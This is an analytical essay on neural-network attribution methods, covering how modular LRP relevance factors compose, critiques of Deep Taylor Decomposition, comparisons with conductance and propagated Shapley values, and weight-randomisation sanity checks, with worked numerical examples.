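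The two graph methods differ in how they treat walks that are only partly inside the node. Subgraph relevance leaves them out and gives the node 0.30. Symbolic XAI, which scores logical combinations of features, includes them and gives 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, where 0.45 is the relevance of walks that stay in the other node. It can also score "both nodes" by adding the relevance of the walks that visit each of them, 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

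Xiong and colleagues had already defined a range of scores in between, by multiplying a walk's relevance by a discount α for each layer in which the walk is outside the node. With α = 0.5, the first node gets 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.425. Setting α = 0 gives plain subgraph relevance. The best α was close to zero for synthetic graphs in which the surroundings of the important part were random, but larger values sometimes ranked the nodes better on molecules and film reviews.

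### An additive score for sets of neurons

Joint relevance doesn't divide the output among groups of neurons in different layers. Adding a neuron from a new layer usually makes the score smaller, as when x₁ alone has 0.45 but x₁ and h₁ together have 0.30. Xiong and colleagues therefore describe an alternative, additive relevance, in which every walk shares its relevance equally among its neurons and a set receives whatever its members collect. In the two-module example each walk has three neurons, counting y, so the set of x₁ and h₁ gets

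0.30 × 2/3 + 0.15 × 1/3 + 0.10 × 1/3 = 0.283.

Additive relevances of separate sets add up, and all the neurons in the network together have a relevance of one.

A shorter calculation, (0.45 + 0.40)/3, gives the same number. Every walk has exactly one neuron in each layer, so the additive relevance of a set is always the sum of its neurons' individual relevances divided by the number of layers. It therefore doesn't show how the neurons work together. The set would still get 0.283 if h₁ passed all its relevance to x₂ and no relevance ran through both x₁ and h₁.

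This fits what Xiong and colleagues saw in VGG-16, where they compared two selections of neuron clusters across five layers. The additive heatmaps changed much less with the selection than the joint ones did. They think this is because additive relevance also counts walks that pass through only part of the selected set.

They leave the uses of additive relevance to future work, but suggest it could divide an output among circuits, which are groups of neurons that perform a task together. For modules in series, additive relevance would mostly measure depth, because each layer as a whole gets the same amount. Four complete layers of a ten-layer network always get 0.4 of the total, whatever they compute.

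The virtual copies also count as layers. In the example, inserting one copying layer between the hidden neurons and y leaves the joint relevances unchanged but lowers the additive relevance of x₁ and h₁ from 0.283 to 0.85/4 = 0.213. A recurrent network unfolded over 100 steps has more than 100 layers, most of them full of copied inputs. Before comparing circuits in such a network, a builder would have to decide whether a copy should get the same credit as a neuron that computes something.

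## When the product is exact but the explanation is wrong

Multiplying the module factors gives the same result as adding up all the walks, however the builder chose the shares. To see this, take the cancelling network from the previous section (g₁ = h₁ + h₂, g₂ = h₁, y = g₁ − g₂) and fill its tables with arbitrary numbers. Suppose y gives 0.2 of its relevance to g₁ and 0.8 to g₂, g₁ gives 0.9 to h₁ and 0.1 to h₂, and g₂ gives 0.3 to h₁ and 0.7 to h₂. The product is

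R(h₁|y) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42,

which leaves 0.58 for h₂. The four walks carry 0.18, 0.02, 0.24 and 0.56, which add up to one and agree with the product. But the walk with the most relevance runs from g₂ to h₂, and the network has no such connection.

In general, if every column of the matrices A and B sums to one, and **1** is a row of ones, then **1**AB = **1**B = **1**, so every column of the product also sums to one. This proof doesn't depend on the model. An exact product and a correct total are therefore not evidence of faithfulness, because even the worst possible explanation would have both.

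A builder can still usefully test code on a small network by comparing the product of the module factors with a layer-by-layer pass through the undivided network. This catches the mismatched neuron orders described earlier, which don't show up in the totals.

### Two networks with the same outputs

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that attribution methods should satisfy implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Its first reason is that attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, without reference to what happens in between. The second is practical. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function. If the attributions differed too, they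 would partly reflect the starting point.

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because derivatives obey the chain rule. In the cancelling network, the derivative of y with respect to h₁ is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, the same as in a network that computes y = h₂ directly. LRP passes down finite contributions instead of derivatives, and Sundararajan and colleagues say the chain rule generally fails for these. Their formula doesn't quite show this. It multiplies two ratios of finite differences, and if each stage has only one neuron, the middle difference cancels and the chain rule holds. The problem arises when a stage has several neurons, because the method must then divide a finite change among them, and two equivalent networks can divide it at different points.

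Their counterexample consists of two small networks:

p = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

q = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, it makes no difference whether the network subtracts the 1 inside or outside the inner ReLU. If x₁ is below 1, both networks output zero. So p and q always agree, and at x = (3, 1) both equal 1.

Column normalisation without the bias still treats them differently. The output neuron of p receives contributions of 3 and −1, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets −0.5. The output neuron of q receives 2 and −1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1.

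The bias causes the difference here. If it stays visible as an extra input, LRP-0 gives 3 to x₁, −1 to x₂ and −1 to the bias in both networks. The same holds for ReLU networks in general, because LRP-0 with a visible bias is the gradient times the input, and equivalent networks have the same gradient. Whether LRP fails implementation invariance therefore depends on the rule and on how the bias is treated, although *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists it among the methods that fail.

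### Relevance for a neuron with no effect

Rules that favour positive contributions can fail even without a bias. In the cancelling network, y always equals h₂ as long as h₁ and h₂ are not negative, so h₁ has no effect on the output. At h = (1, 1), the rules divide the relevance as follows:

| Rule | g₁ | g₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, γ = 0 (LRP-0) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.1 | 1.833 | −0.833 | 0.083 | 0.917 |
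| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.333 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Z-plus | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Relevance reaches h₁ by two routes that should cancel. The gamma rule multiplies the positive weight from g₁ to y by 1 + γ but leaves the negative weight from g₂ unchanged, so the routes no longer cancel. h₁ is left with a relevance of γ / (1 + 2γ), which approaches the one half that z-plus gives as γ grows.

A small γ is less safe than it looks from the table. At h = (9, 1) the output is still 1 and h₁ still has no effect, but the two routes through h₁ are nine times as strong. As a result, h₁ gets 0.45 of the relevance with γ = 0.1 and 0.82 with γ = 1.

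In all these cases, the relevance in each layer adds up to one and the product is exact. A network that computed y = h₂ directly would give 0 and 1 under all four rules. Replacing the module with this simpler one could therefore change its factor from 1/3 and 2/3 to 0 and 1 without changing its outputs.

The results for h₁ also violate the more basic requirement that an input with no effect on the function should get zero relevance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* calls this requirement Dummy. People can reasonably disagree about whether equivalent networks need identical explanations, but it is much harder to defend giving a third of the relevance to a neuron that could take any non-negative value without changing the output.

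### Deep Taylor Decomposition

If conservation can't determine the shares, they need another justification. For LRP, this is usually Deep Taylor Decomposition, the theory mentioned earlier in support of LRP-all. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) introduced it.

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a sum of terms, one for each input. Each term is the slope in that input times the input's distance from the chosen point. If the function is zero at that point, called the root point, the terms divide up the output. One expansion rarely works for a whole deep network, because the network's slopes vary erratically and good root points are hard to find. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor assumed to be constant. An active ReLU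 neuron is linear, so the expansion has no error as long as that assumption holds.

Each LRP rule then corresponds to a choice of root point. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights of 3 and −1, so its total is 2. Any point where the second input is three times the first is a root point.

| Rule | Root point | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 1.2 and −0.2 |
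| Z-plus | (0.33, 1) | 1 and 0 |
| w² | (0.4, 1.2) | 0.9 and 0.1 |

Under z-plus, for example, the first input moves from 1/3 to 1 and contributes 3 × 2/3 = 2, the whole total. The second input doesn't move, so it contributes nothing. The w² rule uses the root point closest to the actual input.

Samek and colleagues see this as a strength of LRP, because a builder can choose root points that suit each type of layer. They prefer root points that are possible activations and lie close to the data, so they favour gamma over LRP-0 in the convolutional layers, where the root point of LRP-0 is at the origin. But these preferences still leave many root points to choose from. All four root points in the table are possible ReLU activations, and the closest one gives the second input a positive share even though that input lowered the total. If negative root points are also allowed, any two shares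 that add up to one correspond to some root point of this neuron.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined what happens when the expansions are chained through a network, to find out why some of these explanations barely respond to the network's upper layers. A ReLU network consists of many linear regions, each with a constant gradient. The Taylor argument only works if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf proved that going layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region from which the root point can be chosen.

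They also proved that the theory leaves two unattractive options. If the root points stay fixed within a region, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point, which is close to the simple method it was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, as they do under gamma and z-plus, the relevance in lower layers also depends on that movement. The theory doesn't restrict the movement, so a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation.

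Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules (LRP-0, gamma, w² and z-plus) keep root points in the input's linear region, using 1,000 random inputs to a network of three layers with ten neurons each. Every rule produced some root points where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input. Some root points even gave the same network output as the input, so moving from them to the input explains nothing about that output. These counterexamples refute a guarantee that the rules stay in the linear region, but the network was small and untrained, so they don't show how badly explanations of trained models suffer.

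The constant in the relevance model is also in dispute. Samek and colleagues argue that it is nearly constant because it depends on the activations only through sums over many neurons, which dilute the effect of any one neuron. Sixt and Landgraf reply that it can be constant only locally, as long as the root point stays in the input's linear region, and they found in an experiment that the root point often lies outside that region.

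I think the critique succeeds in showing that Deep Taylor Decomposition doesn't guarantee faithful explanations. It shows that the theory can't be used to distinguish faithful rules from unfaithful ones, but not that any particular rule is unfaithful. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP that recommends asking users which kind of explanation they find most understandable. That is a sensible way to design a display, but it selects explanations for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

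*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the modular method, still describes LRP as mathematically justified by Deep Taylor Decomposition. The modular method can multiply its factors without that theory, but we need some reason to believe that the shares inside them are correct.

### Why one might still prefer a robust rule

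The best argument for gamma and z-plus is the practical one that they can make explanations less noisy. Samek and colleagues point out that LRP-0 gives noisy explanations in deep networks because it follows the gradient closely, and the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. Gamma helps with the unstable neuron from an earlier section, whose contributions were 1 and −0.999. With γ = 1, its shares are 1.998 and −0.998, and raising the first contribution to 1.001 changes them only to 1.996 and −0.996.

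The stability comes from the same step that gave relevance to h₁. Gamma strengthens positive contributions so that they no longer nearly cancel the negative ones. This helps when the near-cancellation is noise and hurts when the network relies on it. Which case is more common has to be tested for each model, but there is some evidence in favour of gamma. In the image transformer tests described earlier, switching the linear layers from epsilon to gamma more than doubled one method's faithfulness score.

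A second defence is to reject implementation invariance itself. Samek and colleagues describe dependence on the network's structure as a drawback accepted in return for a fast and robust method, but for internal neurons an explanation arguably should depend on that structure. The neurons g₁ and g₂ exist in only one of the two networks that compute y = h₂. An engineer who wants to prune or repair that network needs to know that h₁ feeds both neurons, and an explanation that was the same for both networks couldn't include this.

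I find this a convincing argument against applying implementation invariance to internal routes, but it doesn't justify the scores for h₁. LRP-0 gives the two routes through h₁ relevances of 1 and −1, which match the effects of cutting them but still sum to zero for h₁. With γ = 1 the routes get 0.67 and −0.33, which match neither the mechanism nor the function. Anyone who defends a rule because it explains the mechanism should therefore be willing to test it by intervening on the mechanism.

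### When every factor is right

So far the errors have come from the rules inside the modules. But a product can also be questionable when every factor in it is beyond dispute. Consider an invented network with two modules:

h = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 1), and y = h, up to a maximum of 1.

At x = (2, 2), x₁ contributes 2 to h and x₂ contributes 1, so h = 3 and y = 1. The lower module adds two separate terms, so its shares are 2/3 and 1/3. The upper module has only one input, so that input must get all of the relevance. The product therefore gives x₁ 0.67 of the relevance and x₂ 0.33.

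These shares are hard to justify for the network as a whole. Like the saturating network in an earlier section, this one reaches its maximum with either input alone. The lower module's shares describe how h came to be 3, but y would have been the same if h had been 1. A module factor doesn't depend on what the modules above do with the module's outputs, so it can be reused, but it also can't account for this saturation.

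Two other families of methods compose attributions across layers or models, and they handle this problem differently.

### Conductance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which moves in small steps along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. At each step, the method multiplies the gradient by the change in the input, and it adds up these products to get the scores. The scores sum to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent.

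Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended this to hidden neurons. They used the chain rule to split the gradient of each input among the neurons it passes through. The conductance of a hidden neuron h is

Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫ (∂F/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα,

where F is the network's output, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The conductances in each layer add up to the change in output, so this method conserves relevance too. It also gives zero to any neuron that has no effect on the output. In the cancelling network, with a baseline of zero, h₁ gets 0 and h₂ gets 1.

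In the capped network, both inputs rise together from 0 to 2. Halfway there, x₁ has brought h to 1 and y to its maximum. x₂ starts contributing to h only after that point, when y can no longer rise, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Without the cap, they would get 2 and 1. x₁'s share of h's conductance therefore depends on the module above, going from 2/3 without the cap to 1 with it.

Conductance therefore has no module factor that a builder could compute once and then combine with any upper module. The derivatives multiply exactly at each point along the path, but the average of their product generally differs from the product of their averages, so the builder has to multiply them at every step before adding up the results.

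The calculation can still follow module boundaries to some extent. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that a neuron's total conductance equals integrated gradients applied directly to the hidden layer, along the path the lower layers produce as the input changes. Scoring the neurons at a boundary therefore requires only their activations at each step and the gradient of the part of the network above them.

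### Shapley values through a series of models

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, addressed a case where modules belong to different companies. A bank may base its lending decisions partly on a credit score and a fraud score, each produced by another firm's private model. Their method, DeepSHAP, lets the bank attribute its decision to the two scores and send those attributions to the firms. Each firm then divides its portion among its own input features and sends the result back, so no company has to reveal its model.

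For each model in the series, the method calculates how much each input contributed to each output's change from its baseline value, using Shapley values or an approximation to them. Dividing these contributions by the output's total change gives fractions that add up to one. Multiplying the fractions by the output's relevance distributes that relevance among the inputs. In the terms used here, the fractions form a module factor, with changes from a baseline in place of activations.

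The totals are exact at every stage, but the final scores are exact Shapley values only if every model in the series is linear. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) says that the chain rule and its local approximations bias the estimates of DeepLIFT, a closely related method. In the capped network, propagation gives x₁ 0.67 and x₂ 0.33, while the true Shapley values for the whole network are 0.5 each.

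Chen and colleagues reduce a different error by averaging over many baselines. When the baseline was a single black image, dark pixels got almost no credit, even if the object was black. Using 1,000 random training images as baselines corrected this. But averaging doesn't remove the error from multiplying the factors.

| Method | Exact | Approximate | Capped network (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised LRP | Layer totals and the product of module factors | The effect of each input on the whole network | 0.67, 0.33 |
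| Conductance | Layer totals and zero for neurons with no effect; the chain rule at each point on the path | The integral, as a finite sum | 1, 0 |
| Propagated Shapley values | Totals at every stage and the product of the fractions | Shapley values, unless every model is linear | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Shapley values of the whole network | Average effect over every order of adding inputs | Nothing, if one can afford every combination of inputs | 0.5, 0.5 |

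Integrated gradients and whole-network Shapley values both satisfy implementation invariance, yet they give different answers here. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of even a small set of reasonable requirements, and conclude that choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep.

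### Axioms against interventions

A method with better theoretical properties isn't always better at predicting what happens when neurons are removed. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared scores for the filters of an image classifier with the drop in the class score from removing each one. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for the gradient times the activation, a simpler method that doesn't conserve relevance. They had warned that removing filters one at a time favours the gradient, because removing a filter is much like measuring a gradient in one large step. Conductance did better when they used the scores to choose features for new classifiers. With five features, average accuracy over four tasks was 69 per cent for conductance and 57 per cent for the gradient times the activation.

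Shrikumar and colleagues removed many neurons at once, which is closer to the test a claim about a module needs. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they reset the 10 per cent of neurons in a layer that were furthest from their baseline values, then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 146 for DeepLIFT with its default settings and 256 for conductance. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance. DeepLIFT predicted the intervention better on this test even though it has a weaker theoretical basis, since it violates implementation invariance.

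DeepLIFT's advantage came from its default rule for the fully connected layers, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. When Shrikumar and colleagues switched to its simpler rule throughout, the error rose to 255, almost the same as for conductance. Both versions conserve the total, so nobody could have chosen between them by checking conservation.

Chen and colleagues also tested their method by removing features. In a simulated lending pipeline with 22 features, it performed about as well as the best methods that need access to every model, and ran several orders of magnitude faster. They recommend it mainly for debugging models and finding scientific leads, and prefer exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Lending is a high-stakes decision, but they note that exact methods often can't be used there because the companies won't share their models.

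## Checking by weight randomisation that later modules still matter

The modules nearest the output help determine which prediction the network makes, such as "cat" or "dog", so an explanation of the prediction should depend on them. One way to check is to replace their weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same even though the prediction has changed, it can't show how the network reached that prediction. If the explanation changes, that is only weak evidence that it is faithful, because an explanation made of random noise would change too.

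### The original sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for heatmaps of image classifiers. They randomised the weights in two ways. The cascading version starts with the top layer and works down until the whole network is random. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. They then compared each new heatmap with the original, using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

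Heatmaps of the plain gradient changed, so the gradient passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

In one network, gradient times input, which matches LRP-0 in a ReLU network without biases, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Taking absolute values can therefore make a method look insensitive to the weights when it isn't.

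### How the output stops mattering

Passing relevance down in normalised shares can make it almost independent of the output being explained. Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 0.75 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.25 to the second, and the second passes 0.25 and 0.75. We explain two outputs, one starting with all its relevance on the first neuron and the other with all of it on the second. One layer down, the first neuron holds 0.75 in one explanation and 0.25 in the other, a difference of 0.5. After two layers it holds 0.625 and 0.375, a difference of 0.25. The difference halves at every layer, so after ten layers it is about 0.001 and both explanations are practically (0.5, 0.5).

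The product of the ten tables has nearly identical columns, so it is close to a rank-one matrix. The columns of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of a single column, and here they would be equal because each sums to one. Such a matrix produces the same relevance at the bottom regardless of what relevance enters at the top.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that products of non-negative matrices converge to rank one as the chain gets longer. Each column of a longer product is a positive combination of the earlier columns, so the angles between columns can only shrink. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Two non-negative columns are orthogonal when their upper neurons share no lower neurons. This is the case for virtual copies, because each passes everything to its own original. A layer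 that only copies therefore doesn't bring the explanations closer together.

Collapse also stops joint relevance from showing which neurons work together, because it then always equals the product of the neurons' separate relevances. The two differ only when upper neurons pass down different shares. In the earlier two-module network, for example, the joint relevance of x₁ and h₁ was 0.30, while the product was 0.18.

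A collapsed product isn't necessarily wrong. If the network itself averages its inputs in the proportions 0.75 and 0.25 at every layer, both outputs really are almost the same average after ten layers. The explanation is wrong when later layers separate what earlier ones mixed, as in this invented network:

g₁ = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂, g₂ = 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

y₁ = 1.5g₁ − 0.5g₂, y₂ = 1.5g₂ − 0.5g₁

The second layer undoes the first, so y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂. At x = (1, 1), the z-plus rule, which keeps only positive contributions, assigns all of y₁'s relevance to g₁, then passes 0.75 to x₁ and 0.25 to x₂, even though x₂ has no effect on y₁. If we stack ten copies of this network, the outputs still equal the inputs, but z-plus assigns almost exactly half of y₁'s relevance to each input. LRP-0 assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ at any depth.

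### Shares that grow

LRP-0 gets this right because its shares for the second layer are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which double the difference that the first layer halves. If every layer had these signed shares, the difference between the two explanations would double at each layer, and after ten layers the explanations would be (512.5, −511.5) and (−511.5, 512.5). Each column of shares and each explanation would still sum to one.

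With two neurons, each layer multiplies the difference by the gap between the first entries of its columns, which is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in the non-negative example and 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 in the signed one. Non-negative shares can't produce a gap larger than 1. Signed shares can, but the signed columns (1.5, −0.5) and (1.2, −0.2) have a gap of only 0.3, so a chain of layers with these columns collapses faster than the non-negative one.

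A chain that doubles differences at each layer would pass a randomisation test easily, but it also magnifies trivial changes. If the relevance entering the ten layers changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.501, 0.499), the result changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.524, −0.524). Such a large change could be correct, since a network with those weights would also be extremely sensitive to the difference between its inputs, but the size of the change doesn't show whether it is correct.

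### Which rules collapsed

Sixt and colleagues used 200 images to test VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with four convolutional layers and two dense ones. They sent pairs of random relevance vectors down through each network and measured the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They left the weights and activations unchanged, so they were measuring how the propagation rule behaves in the trained network.

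| Method | Did the relevance vectors converge? |
|---|---|
| Z-plus, also used by Excitation Backprop and Deep Taylor Decomposition | Yes, and among the fastest |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use signal directions estimated from data | Yes, PatternAttribution more slowly |
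| Guided backpropagation, Deconv and RectGrad, which remove some gradients on the way down | Yes |
| LRP-0 | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

Every method that converged reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 on VGG-16. That rule converged less strongly, but its heatmaps were noisy. For z-plus, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the small six-layer network.

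Two further tests gave the same grouping. When Sixt and colleagues explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the converging methods' heatmaps barely changed (SSIM close to 1), while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On VGG-16, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical for a picture containing both animals. When they randomised the weights from the last layer backwards, the converging methods' heatmaps stayed similar even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept guided backpropagation's heatmaps identical when early layers were randomised, so the original result was partly an artefact. Guided backpropagation still ignored the last layer in their own test, however.

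DeepLIFT, which explains changes from a reference input, tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each turn into the other at negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT collapsed too. *When Explanations Lie* counts LRP-0 as a gradient method, and so describes DeepLIFT as the only modified backpropagation method that does not collapse. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT's heatmaps change when weights are randomised.

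Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended using different rules in different layers, but this helped only partly. Sixt and colleagues tested such a mixture, with LRP-0 in the dense layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomising the dense layers changed the heatmap, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or dimmer. The details within each region stayed the same because the relevance began to converge as soon as it reached the alpha-beta layers. On ResNet-50, the mixture didn't prevent the collapse.

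### What this means for the 2026 experiments

Xiong and colleagues used nearly the same mixture for VGG-16 in May 2026, with z-plus in the convolutional layers and epsilon in the dense ones, so the concern applies to their results. It applies less to their channel scores, which link layers 26 and 28, the last two convolutional layers, because relevance has few layers over which to converge. The heatmaps for those channels are more exposed, because the relevance passes through about a dozen more layers to reach the pixels. Choosing another channel can move the relevance to another part of the picture, but it may hardly affect which details stand out there. The heatmap on the bird's head is therefore better evidence of where in the picture the channels responded than of which features they responded to.

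The cluster scores link the ends of the first and fifth blocks, which are 11 convolutional layers apart. If the shares collapsed completely over that distance, each joint score would be the product of two separate scores. Convolutions connect only nearby positions, so the collapse should be mostly local, and the scores could still reflect whether two clusters cover the same part of the image. Removing neurons from the network is a better test of how much the scores reflect beyond this overlap.

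After normalisation, the rule for the earlier 100-step recurrent network was also z-plus, and Sixt and colleagues expect such rules to converge in unrolled recurrent networks. Relevance may therefore no longer depend on which class it came from by the time it reaches step 80. The explanation could still single out step 80 correctly, because finding the step that mattered doesn't require knowing which class it favoured.

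For temporal graph networks, Xiong and colleagues used the gamma rule with γ = 0.1, which allows negative shares. The theorem doesn't cover that rule, but the result for α = 2 and β = 1 shows that negative shares alone don't always prevent collapse.

### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom developed LRP, disputed what randomisation tests measure in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first showed that two tests ranked explanation methods differently on three image classifiers. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did worse than gradient methods when the weights were randomised, but better when the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image were replaced with blurred copies and the drop in the prediction was measured.

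One reason is that SSIM favours noisy heatmaps. It is close to zero for any two heatmaps whose pixels are uncorrelated, so a method that returned new random numbers each time would get a nearly perfect score on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still behaves partly like the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful explanation has to give that pixel no relevance before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay important. If one of two equally large groups of neurons is at least ten times as active as the other, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the less active group about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more under random weights. When they randomised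 VGG-16 above layer 12, the LRP heatmaps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish and ignored grass and water.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, because most of the signal went around that layer. The explanation hardly changed, as it should when the scores remain so similar.

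Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. They suggest leaving out inputs that the lower layers ignore and relevance that travels through skip connections, though they admit such corrections are hard to define for networks in general.

This is a convincing argument against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change, but it doesn't refute the rank-one result. Sixt and colleagues used the trained network for both their random relevance vectors and their comparison of cat and spaniel, so neither random upper layers nor preserved activations can explain the agreement. The blurring test doesn't contradict the collapse either, because most of the images in these datasets contain one class of object, and a heatmap that marked the object regardless of the target class could do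 well on the test.

### Later versions

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the test in two ways. The first change averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each input before comparing them. This only slightly reduces the advantage that noisy methods have. The largest SSIM gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, and z-plus scored almost the same as before. Noise that averaging can remove therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap.

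The second version randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes. It sorts the scores into bins and calculates the entropy of the histogram, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. A method that always returns noise doesn't score well, because its entropy is already high before randomisation. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. But a histogram doesn't record which pixel has which score, so if randomisation moved all the relevance from one input to another, this measure wouldn't change.

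Hedström and colleagues also recommend randomising from the bottom up, so that the original lower layers can't preserve the heatmap's structure. This order is sensible for testing whether an explanation depends on the model at all, but it can't show whether the later modules matter. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), the structure of the heatmaps disappeared as soon as the first layer was randomised, whichever end the test started from.

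The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed the check.

Researchers still use the test in several forms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists randomising the whole network, single layers, or successive layers in either order. *Playing the network backward* keeps the cascading version but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the heatmaps. This measure would count a heatmap with every sign reversed as unchanged, which is a serious drawback when negative relevance means evidence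 against a prediction.

### Testing one module at a time

A modular decomposition allows a more specific version of Adebayo and colleagues' independent test. To find out whether an upper module affects the input scores, a builder can hold the lower module's factor fixed:

1. Explain one output as usual, and store the lower module's factor and the relevance at the boundary between the modules.
2. Randomise the upper module's weights, run it on the same boundary activations, and compute its factor again.
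3. Multiply the stored lower factor by the old and the new upper factor, and compare the two products.

The lower factor stays valid because it depends only on the lower module's own weights and activations. In the earlier two-module network, the boundary relevance was 0.4 and 0.6, and x₁ received 0.45. If random weights in the upper module change the boundary relevance to 0.9 and 0.1, x₁ receives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A change of 0.5 at the boundary therefore produces a change of 0.25 at the input. With nine more layers of the same kind below, the change at the input would be about 0.0005.

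Comparing the relevance at the boundary as well as the input scores helps to locate a problem. If the boundary relevance changes but the input scores don't, the lower factor has removed the difference. If the boundary relevance doesn't change, the upper module's rule may ignore the weights, as the flat rule does, or the module may have a single input that must receive all the relevance, like the capped module in the previous section.

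We can also calculate, without randomising anything, how much of a difference the lower factor could let through. For each pair of its columns, we add up the absolute differences between their entries and halve the total. The largest result is the most by which the lower module can multiply a difference at the boundary, if that difference is also measured by adding up absolute differences. It is 0.5 for the shares (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and 2 for the signed shares above. Copied neurons can make this number misleading. In the temporal graph network, the memories of two people who met nobody are copied unchanged and give a value of 1, even if all the other columns have collapsed, so it is better to compare only columns for neurons that receive relevance.

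Randomising the lower module takes more care because it changes that module's outputs, which changes the upper module's factor even though the upper weights stay the same. To isolate the lower module's effect, the builder has to multiply the new lower factor by the upper factor stored before randomisation. The product describes neither the original network nor the randomised one, but it shows how much the scores depend on the lower factor.

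Random weights can also produce an output whose contributions sum to a negative number, and the reversed signs make the explanation appear to change completely. The builder should draw new weights when this happens, and should repeat the test with several draws even when it doesn't.

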